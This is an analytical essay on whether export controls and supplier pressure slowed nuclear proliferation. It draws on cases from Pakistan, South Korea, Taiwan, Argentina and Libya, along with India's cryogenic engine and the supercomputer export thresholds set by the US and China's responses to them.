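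Suppliers also choose whom to help, which can bias estimates of their aid's effect. In other work, Kroenig found that states tend to give sensitive aid to countries with which they share an enemy, and that enemy may be why the recipient wants a bomb. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. After 1974, many suppliers favored buyers that accepted safeguards, so countries with foreign reactors might have shown restraint even if the reactors did nothing to encourage it.

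Individual cases are better evidence that aid can matter, though not of how much it matters on average. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. It is hard to believe that Israel could have done this as quickly without French help.

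### Kemp's case that controls have lost their force

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By contrast, Kemp says in a passage quoted by Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, that a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year could run on one diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, it would fit in a high-school cafeteria, and it might cost as little as $20 million. It would also be very hard to detect.

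Kemp studied the history of centrifuge programs and formerly secret American and British government assessments. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he examined 21 programs and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees with Kemp, though his figures differ slightly. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he writes that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help.

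Most of these countries never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that many states seem satisfied with being able to build one, and that good economic and security ties with countries such as the United States give them reason to stop there. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons, above all the threats they face and the status they seek.

Kemp's evidence about what states can do is stronger than his evidence about what controls have achieved. The countries that developed centrifuges independently include Sweden and Italy, which had strong industries and skilled engineers. But Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991, including centrifuges, and spent billions of dollars without producing a bomb. Kemp treats Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions because their governments could not run a research program well,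 and he accepts that controls make such weaknesses worse.

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all used foreign centrifuge technology. Perhaps they could have managed without it, but they presumably expected imports to save time or reduce the risk of failure. A delay of several years can matter even if a country could eventually build everything itself.

Controls may also keep a state from getting better machines. Enrichment capacity is measured in separative work units. Making the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that the IAEA assumes for a basic bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, starting from natural uranium. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that the early aluminum and steel centrifuges of the European company Urenco each produced one unit a year or less, while its best carbon-fiber models were approaching 100 by 2004. A state would need at least 5,000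 of the early machines to make one bomb's worth a year, but only about 50 of the best ones. Kemp agrees that controls still help to restrict high-performance centrifuges. This is a good reason to keep controls on advanced designs even if export rules cannot stop the spread of the basic machine.

### Supplying technology in return for restraint

Gibbons (2019) argues in *Supply to Deny* that recent research has overstated the dangers of nuclear aid. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. Her case studies show that Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the NPT partly to get Western nuclear technology. Membership brought inspections and made it harder to seek a bomb later.

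Kroenig's results are consistent with this. NPT members in his data were less likely to acquire weapons, and he suggests that the negative result for reactor aid may reflect the treaty's central bargain. Selection is a problem here too, since a government with no plans for a bomb gives up little by joining. But a state that depends on foreign fuel and parts risks losing them if inspectors catch it cheating.

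This approach works only while suppliers offer something buyers want and agree with each other on the conditions. If another supplier offers a comparable reactor with weaker conditions, the buyer can go there instead. Egypt has since turned to Russia and China for nuclear technology and has not accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol.

### Whether controls depend on the great powers

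Gheorghe's theory explains when suppliers can agree on export controls. She calls the great powers "thwarters" because they want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even when other suppliers want sales. Competing sellers offer lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. Great powers can stop this by organizing a cartel, but intense rivalry between them makes cooperation difficult. The theory predicts rapid spread when two superpowers are bitter rivals, slower spread when their rivalry eases, and almost none when a single power dominates.

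She tested it by identifying the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. The table gives her counts of new nuclear states and the rates per decade calculated from them.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
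| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 0.4 |

South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so the total did not rise. The pattern fits the theory, but there are only ten cases, and the date for India is disputed. Gheorghe counts India from its 1974 test, which India called a peaceful explosion. If India is counted from its 1998 weapons tests instead, the numbers become six, two and two, a much less steep decline. The first group also includes the United States and Britain, which did not get the bomb by playing commercial suppliers against each other.

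Demand fell over the same years. Gheorghe counts 12 countries that, in 1975–1980, were seeking the bomb, were seeking the ability to build one quickly, or already had that ability. By 2014 Saudi Arabia was the only country she counted as seeking that ability. She attributes much of this decline to the NSG, since a government may give up if nobody will sell it the equipment. But the NPT, alliances and changes of government could also have reduced the number.

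Romania shows how hard it is to separate the effects of supplier controls from those of political change. In 1967 its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania did not plan to build nuclear weapons because it couldn't, adding, "If it could, it probably would." Romania then bargained with several Western countries at once. A Canadian reactor executive asked of his own side's terms, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 Romania bought shielded chambers from France for handling radioactive material, and by 1985 its scientists had used them to extract plutonium. It never got a full-scale reprocessing plant, which supports Gheorghe's view that supplier controls held it back. But it turned to a purely civilian program only after a revolution overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, so new leaders may have mattered as much as a lack of suppliers.

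The two superpowers kept working together in the NSG through the 1980s, although their wider relations became very hostile after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They evidently did not need to be friendly to cooperate, as long as both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Gheorghe is pessimistic about a world with several competing great powers. She points out that by 2019 China, Russia and the United States could not agree on admitting India and Pakistan to the NSG, and predicts that renewed competition among suppliers will sharply increase the number of nuclear states.

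### Pakistan: from refused buyer to supplier

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power in Pakistan after its defeat by India in December 1971, and the following month he told the country's scientists that he wanted a bomb. Pakistan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and Kroenig dates French help from 1974. In August 1976, the Ford administration pressed France to abandon the sale. France withdrew in 1978, after its engineers had handed over much of the design.

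By then Pakistan was already working on enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, which British, Dutch and German companies had founded in 1971. When he went home in December 1975, he took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers with him. This was eight months before Washington pressed France to abandon the reprocessing sale, so the French refusal cannot have caused the theft. The refusal did make enrichment more important to Pakistan, which now had no quick way to separate plutonium on a large scale.

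The suppliers' names were probably as useful as the drawings. Pakistani buyers ordered steel tubes in the Netherlands, vacuum valves in Switzerland and inverters in Britain. Inverters supply the high-frequency current that drives centrifuge motors, but textile factories use them too. Because the buyers ordered parts rather than complete centrifuges, many of their purchases fell outside the trigger list. Britain tightened its rules on inverters only after some had reached Pakistan.

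China gave Pakistan the help that Western governments were trying to withhold. According to Kroenig, it supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. China was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and shared Pakistan's hostility toward India. The United States had cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear program, but resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington needed Pakistani cooperation. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, though others date it to the 1980s. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

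As Pakistan moved to better centrifuges, it could sell its older machines and designs through a network of foreign middlemen who knew how to get around export controls. According to Kroenig, its sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea ran from 1987 to 2002. The network worked through trading companies in Dubai and had parts made at a factory in Malaysia, where controls were weak. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

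The Pakistani government blamed Khan and a few associates. Kroenig rejects this account, citing evidence that senior officials, including heads of state and army chiefs, actively supported the transfers. Gheorghe also reports that experts doubt it, because the government had shown an interest in exporting centrifuges. Whoever was responsible, no supplier had set conditions that could have prevented the sales, because the design was stolen. A French reprocessing plant, by contrast, would have come with inspections and limits on resale.

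Selling Pakistan the French reprocessing plant could have been worse than refusing the sale. Pakistani engineers would have learned how to separate plutonium and might have built a second plant hidden from inspectors, and they could still have pursued centrifuges. Better security at the Dutch firm and earlier controls on centrifuge parts would have delayed the program without giving Pakistan a plutonium route to the bomb. Chinese restraint would also have delayed it, but Western suppliers could not require that.

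Khan's customers got different amounts of use from what they bought. Libya gave up its equipment in late 2003 without having run an enrichment plant. North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor for its first test in 2006, so the Pakistani technology gave it a second route to the bomb. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network and later built thousands of machines based on the design Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

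## Threatening a cut-off: South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Libya

A supplier that only threatens to end its support keeps its leverage, which the Soviet Union lost when it ended its aid to China. A state that depends on the supplier for loans, reactor fuel or military protection may give up a weapons program to keep receiving them.

Successes of this kind are hard to count. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions against nuclear programs have worked mostly as threats. A government that depends on the United States and expects punishment does not start a program. Governments that start one anyway tend to have little to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposes usually fail. A study of imposed sanctions alone therefore misses the countries that the threat deterred. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which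 discusses Miller's 2018 book on the subject, the reviewer Fuhrmann compares studying only imposed sanctions to judging traffic laws only by the number of speeding tickets.

### How Miller tested the argument

Miller dates the credible threat of a cut-off to the late 1970s. In 1976 and 1977, after India's first nuclear test, Congress passed laws that ended most American aid to countries importing enrichment or reprocessing technology, with some exceptions. If the threat mattered, dependence on the United States should predict restraint better after these laws than before.

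Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. In his book, he treats a country as dependent if it relies on American trade, economic and military aid, or troops stationed on its soil. Dependent countries were less likely to pursue the bomb once the laws were in place, and the pattern held when he took NPT membership into account. By his count, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq have done so since. Both depended very little on the United States.

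Miller also collected 22 cases in which Washington imposed sanctions. By his count, they stopped a program already under way in three, or about 14%. He thinks imposed sanctions can still work if they surprise the target, either because it started its program before the threat of sanctions was credible or because the penalties are heavier than it expected. South Korea and Taiwan both started their programs before Congress acted.

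The NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group date from the same decade as the sanctions laws, so two of the reviewers, Fuhrmann and Julia Macdonald, doubt that anyone can fully separate their effects. Miller answers that supplier controls applied to everyone, while new programs stopped only among countries aligned with the United States. This is a good answer, but American troops both give Washington something to withdraw and protect the host country, which reduces its need for a bomb. The comparison with earlier years helps, because many of these countries had American protection before 1976 too. Still, the test depends on a small number of decisions to start a program.

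Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, points to exceptions Washington made. The Carter administration used waivers to keep shipping reactor fuel to India after a 1978 law restricted such exports, and Washington resumed aid to Pakistan despite its weapons program. Each exception gave other governments a reason to doubt the threat. Macdonald adds that Miller mostly uses foreign governments' actions to infer what they feared, and Miller concedes this.

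### South Korea

President Park Chung-hee began to doubt American protection in 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. His doubts grew the following year, when Nixon made his opening to China without consulting Seoul. In late 1974 Park authorized a secret weapons program called Project 890. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes the program using a 1978 CIA report. By mid-1976 more than 250 people were working on missiles, but only about 50 on nuclear warheads. The CIA thought the warhead team had made little progress because of "internal squabbling and technical incompetence".

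The program also needed plutonium. South Korea sought a research reactor from Canada of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's test, a plant from Belgium for making plutonium fuel, and a pilot reprocessing plant from France. South Korean officials said the French plant was too small for weapons. The Americans calculated that in a year of uninterrupted work it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. South Korea's ambassador admitted this point was "devastating".

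*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) reconstructs the American response from declassified cables. Washington first got Seoul to accept an American veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors. Canada made its reactor sale conditional on Seoul's ratification of the NPT, which followed in April 1975. A French official said there was little money in reprocessing plants and that France would accept a cancellation if its manufacturer recovered its costs.

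Ambassador Richard Sneider did not ask Seoul to cancel the French plant until the late summer of 1975. He warned that a refusal would endanger future nuclear cooperation and an American loan for Kori II, South Korea's second power reactor. The loan was worth $249 million, according to an American memorandum published by the National Security Archive. South Korean ministers still refused. They said that they would lose their credibility with France if they cancelled, and they asked why Japan could buy a much larger French plant.

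In early 1976 Washington went further and threatened to end support for the whole nuclear power program. American officials also told Park's advisers that the weapons work endangered the alliance. Park ended the French negotiations in January and suspended Project 890 in December. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reports from South Korean foreign ministry documents that Park gave up because of strong American opposition. Macdonald found little such evidence from the target's side in Miller's book.

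The threat was not the only reason Park backed down. Hayes and Moon think the main reason was that the United States had shown it would defend South Korea. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in a dispute over a poplar tree at the border, Washington sent a fleet of warships and flew B-52 bombers daily while its troops cut the tree down. Park may also have been bargaining. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* describes the view of some scholars that he was willing to stop if he got enough in return, and delayed his decision while he negotiated.

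The setback to South Korea's nuclear ambitions was less final than Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, suggested. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that he agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow". Burr quotes two White House staff members who had warned in July 1975 that South Korea's "basic incentives" to build the bomb would remain. In January 1977, within a week of taking office, President Carter ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons and an infantry division from South Korea. By September Park had restarted the missile work, although the CIA had found no sign of renewed warhead design by June 1978.

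Carter reversed the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea in 1979. Two years later Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had taken power in a coup, scrapped what remained of the country's nuclear weapons program to win the Reagan administration's support. The threat of losing American protection had helped stop the program earlier, but Carter's first steps toward removing that protection then helped revive part of it.

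### Taiwan

Taiwan was even more exposed to American pressure. By the mid-1970s its power reactors ran on uranium enriched in the United States, and it was looking for ways to reprocess spent fuel from a Canadian-built research reactor. American officials confronted its government in 1976, 1977 and 1978. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes a demand that Taiwan shift its nuclear research from work useful for weapons to work useful for power. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted the demand in April 1977. The following year a visiting American team found signs of a secret enrichment program.

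Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But he knew that Carter was about to recognize the government in Beijing (Carnegie Endowment, 2007) and that Taiwan would still need American security guarantees and weapons afterwards. He declared that his government had no intention of developing a nuclear device.

Despite that promise, a new dispute over secret reprocessing work broke out after Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States in January 1988. Under American pressure, Taiwan shut down the research reactor. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the earlier threats and carried on anyway, because it feared that Washington would abandon it whatever it did, or because it hoped to hide the work. American inspectors and a well-placed defector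 made the work hard to hide. Without them the threat would have been much weaker, since a government that expects to escape detection can expect to keep both its program and its supplies.

### Argentina and the Condor II

In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of shared export rules that is not a treaty. The members agreed they would normally refuse to sell any rocket or drone able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. Officials took 500 kilograms as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometers as the shortest range that would matter strategically in a small region. A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so the rule also counts any range a buyer could gain by reducing the payload. A rocket that carries 800 kilograms for 250 kilometers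 could therefore fall under it. Members judge sales of most parts and dual-use equipment case by case.

Argentina's air force was then developing the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometers and a payload of about 500 kilograms. It could have reached the Falkland Islands, over which Argentina had lost a war to Britain in 1982. Egypt was a partner, Iraq provided money, and West German and Italian firms provided much of the technology. The new rules made those firms' governments responsible for stopping the sales. In 1988 American agents broke up an attempt to smuggle missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt left the project soon afterwards.

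Carlos Menem became Argentina's president in 1989, during hyperinflation, and needed American goodwill to restructure the country's debts. Washington pressed him to destroy the missile, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 made the request more urgent. Menem's government announced the end of the program in 1991 over the air force's objections. It handed the facilities to a new civilian space agency, which later cooperated with NASA. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993.

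Menem had other reasons to give up the Condor. Argentina could hardly afford it, and he had restored relations with Britain in 1990 and was setting up mutual nuclear inspections with Brazil, Argentina's traditional rival. The export controls probably mattered most by keeping the missile unfinished, because a project that still needed foreign parts was easier to give up than a weapon already in service would have been.

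### Libya

By 1993, the United States could use its sanctions on Libya only by offering to lift them. It had little left to threaten, because it had already cut off most trade in 1986. The United Nations added bans on arms sales and air travel in 1992, and on some oil equipment in 1993, over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Libya hands over two Lockerbie suspects, the UN suspends its sanctions, and Libya offers in secret talks to give up chemical weapons |
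| 2000–2002 | Libya orders thousands of centrifuges from the Khan network and obtains a bomb design |
| March 2003 | Libya approaches British intelligence, days before the invasion of Iraq |
| September 2003 | The UN lifts its sanctions after Libya agrees to compensate the Lockerbie families |
| October 2003 | Western governments intercept a shipment of centrifuge parts, and Libya admits American and British experts |
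| December 2003 | Libya announces that it will give up its nuclear and chemical programs and its longer-range missiles |
| 2004–2006 | Washington lifts most sanctions and restores full diplomatic relations |

The 1999 offer shows that Libya wanted a settlement well before the Iraq war. But it kept buying centrifuges for years afterwards, so it had not yet decided to give up the nuclear program. Libya approached Britain just as American forces were about to attack another hostile government over its supposed weapons, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The interception came seven months later, so it cannot have started the talks, but it showed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, that Western intelligence had found his supplier. His government opened its sites soon afterwards. Most likely, Gaddafi had long wanted to end the sanctions, the war made him act sooner, and he disclosed most of the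 nuclear work only when he could no longer hide it.

Jacob (2023) compares Libya with Iraq, Taiwan and Iran and distinguishes sanctions that limit a program's resources from those that change a government's motives. In Libya the effect on motives was probably larger, since the government could still afford the centrifuges. In *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon (2010) studied Libya and both Koreas and found that inducements usually work better than sanctions, especially with adversaries. Libya fits this finding, although the inducement was mostly relief from earlier sanctions, so it would have been worth little without those sanctions.

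### Dependence, promises and protection

All four governments wanted something that Washington controlled, but such dependence can fade. In 1978 South Korea had about $5 billion invested in light-water reactors, financed largely by the American Export-Import Bank. It now builds and exports its own reactors. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes active discussion in South Korea of acquiring nuclear weapons, and points out that Washington has not had to sanction a partner's government over such a program since India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Hayes and Moon expect that South Korea would still lose its foreign uranium if it built a bomb, so some leverage remains. The Belfer Center warns that as the American nuclear industry declines, the United States has less to withhold.

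The target must also believe that its choice will change how the supplier treats it. Andrew Coe, another of Miller's reviewers, argues that American inducements failed with Pakistan because Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it stopped. A threat also fails if the target expects to be punished even after it complies. Miller (2019) therefore recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, backing it with export credits, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons.

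Economic relief does not replace the security a weapon might have provided. South Korea got a combined military command with the United States in 1978, which made American involvement in any new war almost automatic. Taiwan continued to receive American arms, and Argentina made peace with its neighbors and Britain. Gaddafi had only informal assurances that Washington and London wanted him to change his policies, not to remove him.

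In March 2011, during an uprising in Libya, the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces. Rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader drew a similar lesson.

North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 did not create its determination to have the bomb. Later bargains also remained possible, since Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015. Libya had made so little use of its centrifuges that it probably would not have had a working weapon by 2011. But a ruler considering disarmament can see that two of the governments that made the deal with Gaddafi later helped to overthrow him. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect that the United States will find such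 deals harder to make and uphold, and will have to offer more in return. Miller's proposals would make the economic side of a deal more reliable, but export credits would do little to reassure a leader who fears for his life.

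## Building substitutes: rocket engines and supercomputers in India and China

A government that won't abandon a program in exchange for continued supplies can try to build what it was refused. It typically pays for a domestic version that is at first worse than the foreign one, then either catches up or continues to depend on foreign parts. India followed this pattern with rocket engines and supercomputers, and China followed it with supercomputers. If the work began before the refusal, the ban may have sped it up but did not start it.

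### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of propellant than other common fuels. Hydrogen stays liquid only below −253°C, so the engine's pumps have to handle extremely cold liquids close to very hot gas. India wanted such an engine for the upper stage of a rocket that could put two-tonne communications satellites into orbit.

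The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) first studied cryogenic engine technology in 1971, according to the Indian magazine Frontline, but closed the project three years later. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its cryogenic engine technology for about 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because it did not want to take staff away from other rockets. It resumed work in 1982 and had test-fired a small engine by 1988. It then decided to import the technology, expecting this to take six years instead of 15. The French price was now a thousand times higher, Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed.

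In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, agreed to sell India two finished stages and the know-how to make more. ISRO set aside the design for an all-Indian engine, which the Indian government had approved two months earlier for launch in 1995–96.

The Soviet cryogenic engine deal with India broke the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines because the engine's total impulse (its thrust multiplied by its burn time) was about 50 times the limit. S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official, warned that American sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist them. He recalled that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen", according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

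In May 1992 the United States banned trade with ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years. Russia, which had inherited the contract to supply India with engines and the know-how to build them, agreed to withdraw the know-how in return for a $400 million contract for work on the International Space Station and permission to launch nine commercial satellites. It could still sell India finished engines, and India eventually received seven complete stages.

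ISRO started work on a copy of the Russian design in April 1994. Its chairman had said in 1993 that an Indian engine would be ready to fly in about four years, while its engineers privately said ten, according to The Hindu. The engineers had to master vacuum brazing, which joins metal parts in an airless furnace, and build a pump that could move 18 kilograms of propellant a second. Ground tests began in February 2000. The first launch with the Indian engine failed in April 2010. That October, the head of the space program would not rule out asking for more Russian help, Clark reported in *India may seek international help on cryogenic engine* (2010). The engine first flew successfully on January 5, 2014, on a rocket carrying a 1,982-kilogram satellite, the government told the Parliament of India in February 2014.

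The Russian stage's engine came from the abandoned Soviet Moon rocket and had never flown. The stage was heavier and less efficient than promised, so the first flight, in 2001, carried 1.5 tonnes instead of 2.5. Frontline counts two successes in six launches with the Russian stages and blames those stages for two of the four failures. The Indian stage was lighter than the Russian one. Two Indian companies built its engine, and ISRO arranged for Indian suppliers to make the materials, which left the design as the main foreign contribution.

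By ISRO's own estimate, the full Soviet deal would have given India the technology by about 1997, 17 years before the successful flight. The loss was probably smaller, because ISRO's forecasts were poor and even the ready-made Russian stages did not fly until 2001. Some of the delay also came from the attempt to import the technology. ISRO had begun its own work on cryogenic engines before the sanctions, but it shelved an approved design in 1991 in favor of the faster Soviet route and started again from a different design in 1994, after the sanctions had closed that route.

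### PARAM and the refused Crays

According to Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998), the United States refused to sell India a Cray Y-MP supercomputer in the late 1980s on the grounds that India might use it for military purposes. India's weather service already had an older Cray, but American safeguards kept other scientists from using it.

In supercomputing, the refusals do seem to have caused India's program. In *Parallel Computers* (1996), G. Venkataraman describes visiting the government's chief defense scientist in March 1987, when he was a physicist at India's atomic energy department. The scientist told him that India needed a supercomputer to design its Light Combat Aircraft, could not get a Cray, and would have to build its own machine. Indian researchers had built a small experimental four-processor computer in 1986, and in 1988 the government began a much larger effort.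 The new Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) built a civilian machine called PARAM, while Venkataraman's defense laboratory built one called PACE.

A Cray got its speed from a few very powerful processors, which India could not make. Indian engineers instead linked many cheap processors and gave each one part of the problem. The first PARAM, delivered in 1991, used transputers, chips designed to pass data to one another. According to Geospatial World, the American embargo did not cover them because they were British. India Environment Portal's *High tech competition* reports that an advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million rupees, while C-DAC spent 370 million on its first three years of work. That work gave India a computer it could make repeatedly and sell abroad.

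The 1992 PARAM had a peak speed of 1.5 billion calculations a second, but peak speed overstated its usefulness. Linked processors lose time when they have to exchange data constantly, as many weather models require. Lokesh Bhasin, a former C-DAC engineer, helped adapt a forecasting program from the weather service's Cray to run on PARAM. He said in Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* that PARAM's results were inexact and its performance unstable. Bhasin had since joined Cray's parent company, and C-DAC's Vijay Bhatkar replied that the program had been written for a Cray. Still, the weather center reportedly planned to buy another Cray.

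PARAM always depended on foreign processors. The 1992 model combined transputers with chips from the American company Intel. Later versions used processors from Sun and then IBM, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*. Indian engineers could buy American parts and assemble a fast computer of the kind the US government had refused to sell India.

Venkataraman's laboratory tried to reduce this dependence by designing its own chip to speed up PACE's arithmetic. The chip was three times as fast as the Motorola part it replaced. But India had no factory that could make it, and by the time a foreign manufacturer had delivered test pieces, newer processors had surpassed the whole design. The laboratory used a commercial American processor for its next machine.

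### How Washington set the threshold

Cheap processors caused the same trouble for the American officials who decided which computers needed an export license. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, had agreed to control about ten machines by name. In 1991 they replaced the names with a performance threshold, initially set at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure calculated from a computer's hardware. By early 1993 Silicon Graphics was making desktop workstations that exceeded the threshold, and an employee complained to President Clinton when he visited the company.

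The Commerce and Defense Departments asked for a better way to set the performance threshold for computer export controls. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed a floor and a ceiling for it. The floor is the performance of the best computer that the target already has or that the government can no longer keep from it. The ceiling is the lowest performance above the floor that an important military use requires. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters by restricting computers the target can already get, while one above the ceiling lets the target buy a computer it needs for military work.

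Goodman and colleagues set the floor by considering how hard each model was to track. A Cray filled a room and needed the maker's engineers to install it. A workstation was small, cost much less, and was sold through dealers who might not report the final buyer. Owners could also add processors without telling the maker, so a machine sold below the threshold might later exceed it. Goodman and colleagues judged that such models became uncontrollable about two years after launch, once thousands were in use and a second-hand market had developed. This put the floor at about 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995. American machines at that level were already faster than most, if not all, of the computers that Russia, China and India had built.

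To find the ceiling, Goodman and colleagues asked people who ran American military programs for the smallest computer that would do each job. Many research and design tasks needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so controls could no longer prevent them. They thought this was also true of designing a basic nuclear weapon. But one group of tasks, including radar imaging and acoustic sensor development, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000.

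A threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 was therefore workable in 1995, but Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, more than the radar and sensor work needed, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Better algorithms also tend to reduce the computing power a given task needs. No workable threshold would remain unless new and more demanding military uses appeared.

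In January 1996 the US government set a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, and 2,000 for military ones. In *Export Controls* (1998), the GAO criticized the basis for the change. It found no empirical evidence that exports of less powerful machines were uncontrollable, and no assessment of what the buying countries could do with them. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers when their own study had put the threshold for uncontrollable machines at 4,000.

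The auditors were right that the floor was a matter of judgment. They found that China and India could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions, and they saw no evidence that buyers had secretly upgraded American ones. But some sales still evaded the controls. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer without a license to a Chinese military research institute, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained IBM machines illegally. The United States got the Sun computer back, but it took two years of negotiation to have the IBM machines moved to a civilian center. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes both cases.

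The table gives their dates and figures. The March 2000 values come from a Bureau of Export Administration rule. From 1996, the limits are those for the group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

| Date | Threshold for a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military |
| March 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military |
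| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials were mostly following the market. A single Intel Itanium processor ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and the 2002 limit matched a popular server that held 32 of them. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have needed a license under the 1996 rules for civilian buyers in China. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he would have ended the controls, but a 1997 law required him to keep them.

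In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second. The new formula multiplies each processor's calculations per cycle by its cycles per second, applies a weight of 0.9 for specialized vector processors, like those in a Cray, or 0.3 for others, and adds the results. A machine with 100 ordinary processors, each performing four calculations per cycle at three billion cycles a second, has a raw speed of 1.2 teraflops but counts as only 0.36. The lower weight let companies sell larger clusters of ordinary chips before they needed a license. Those chips kept improving, and the Bureau raised the limit again in 2011.

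### China's processors and the 2015 ban

Even when fast chips are widely available, a government can forbid its companies to sell them to particular buyers. In February 2015 the United States placed China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centers on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters cannot supply without a license. The Federal Register (2015) states that the university had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the machines were believed to be used in "nuclear explosive activities". The listing kept Intel from supplying the chips for a planned upgrade of the Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world.

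In June 2016 China announced a machine about three times as fast, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. It performed 93 quadrillion calculations a second (93 petaflops) on the standard test. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors, linked by a Chinese network. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged each processor about as fast as the Intel chip that China could no longer import.

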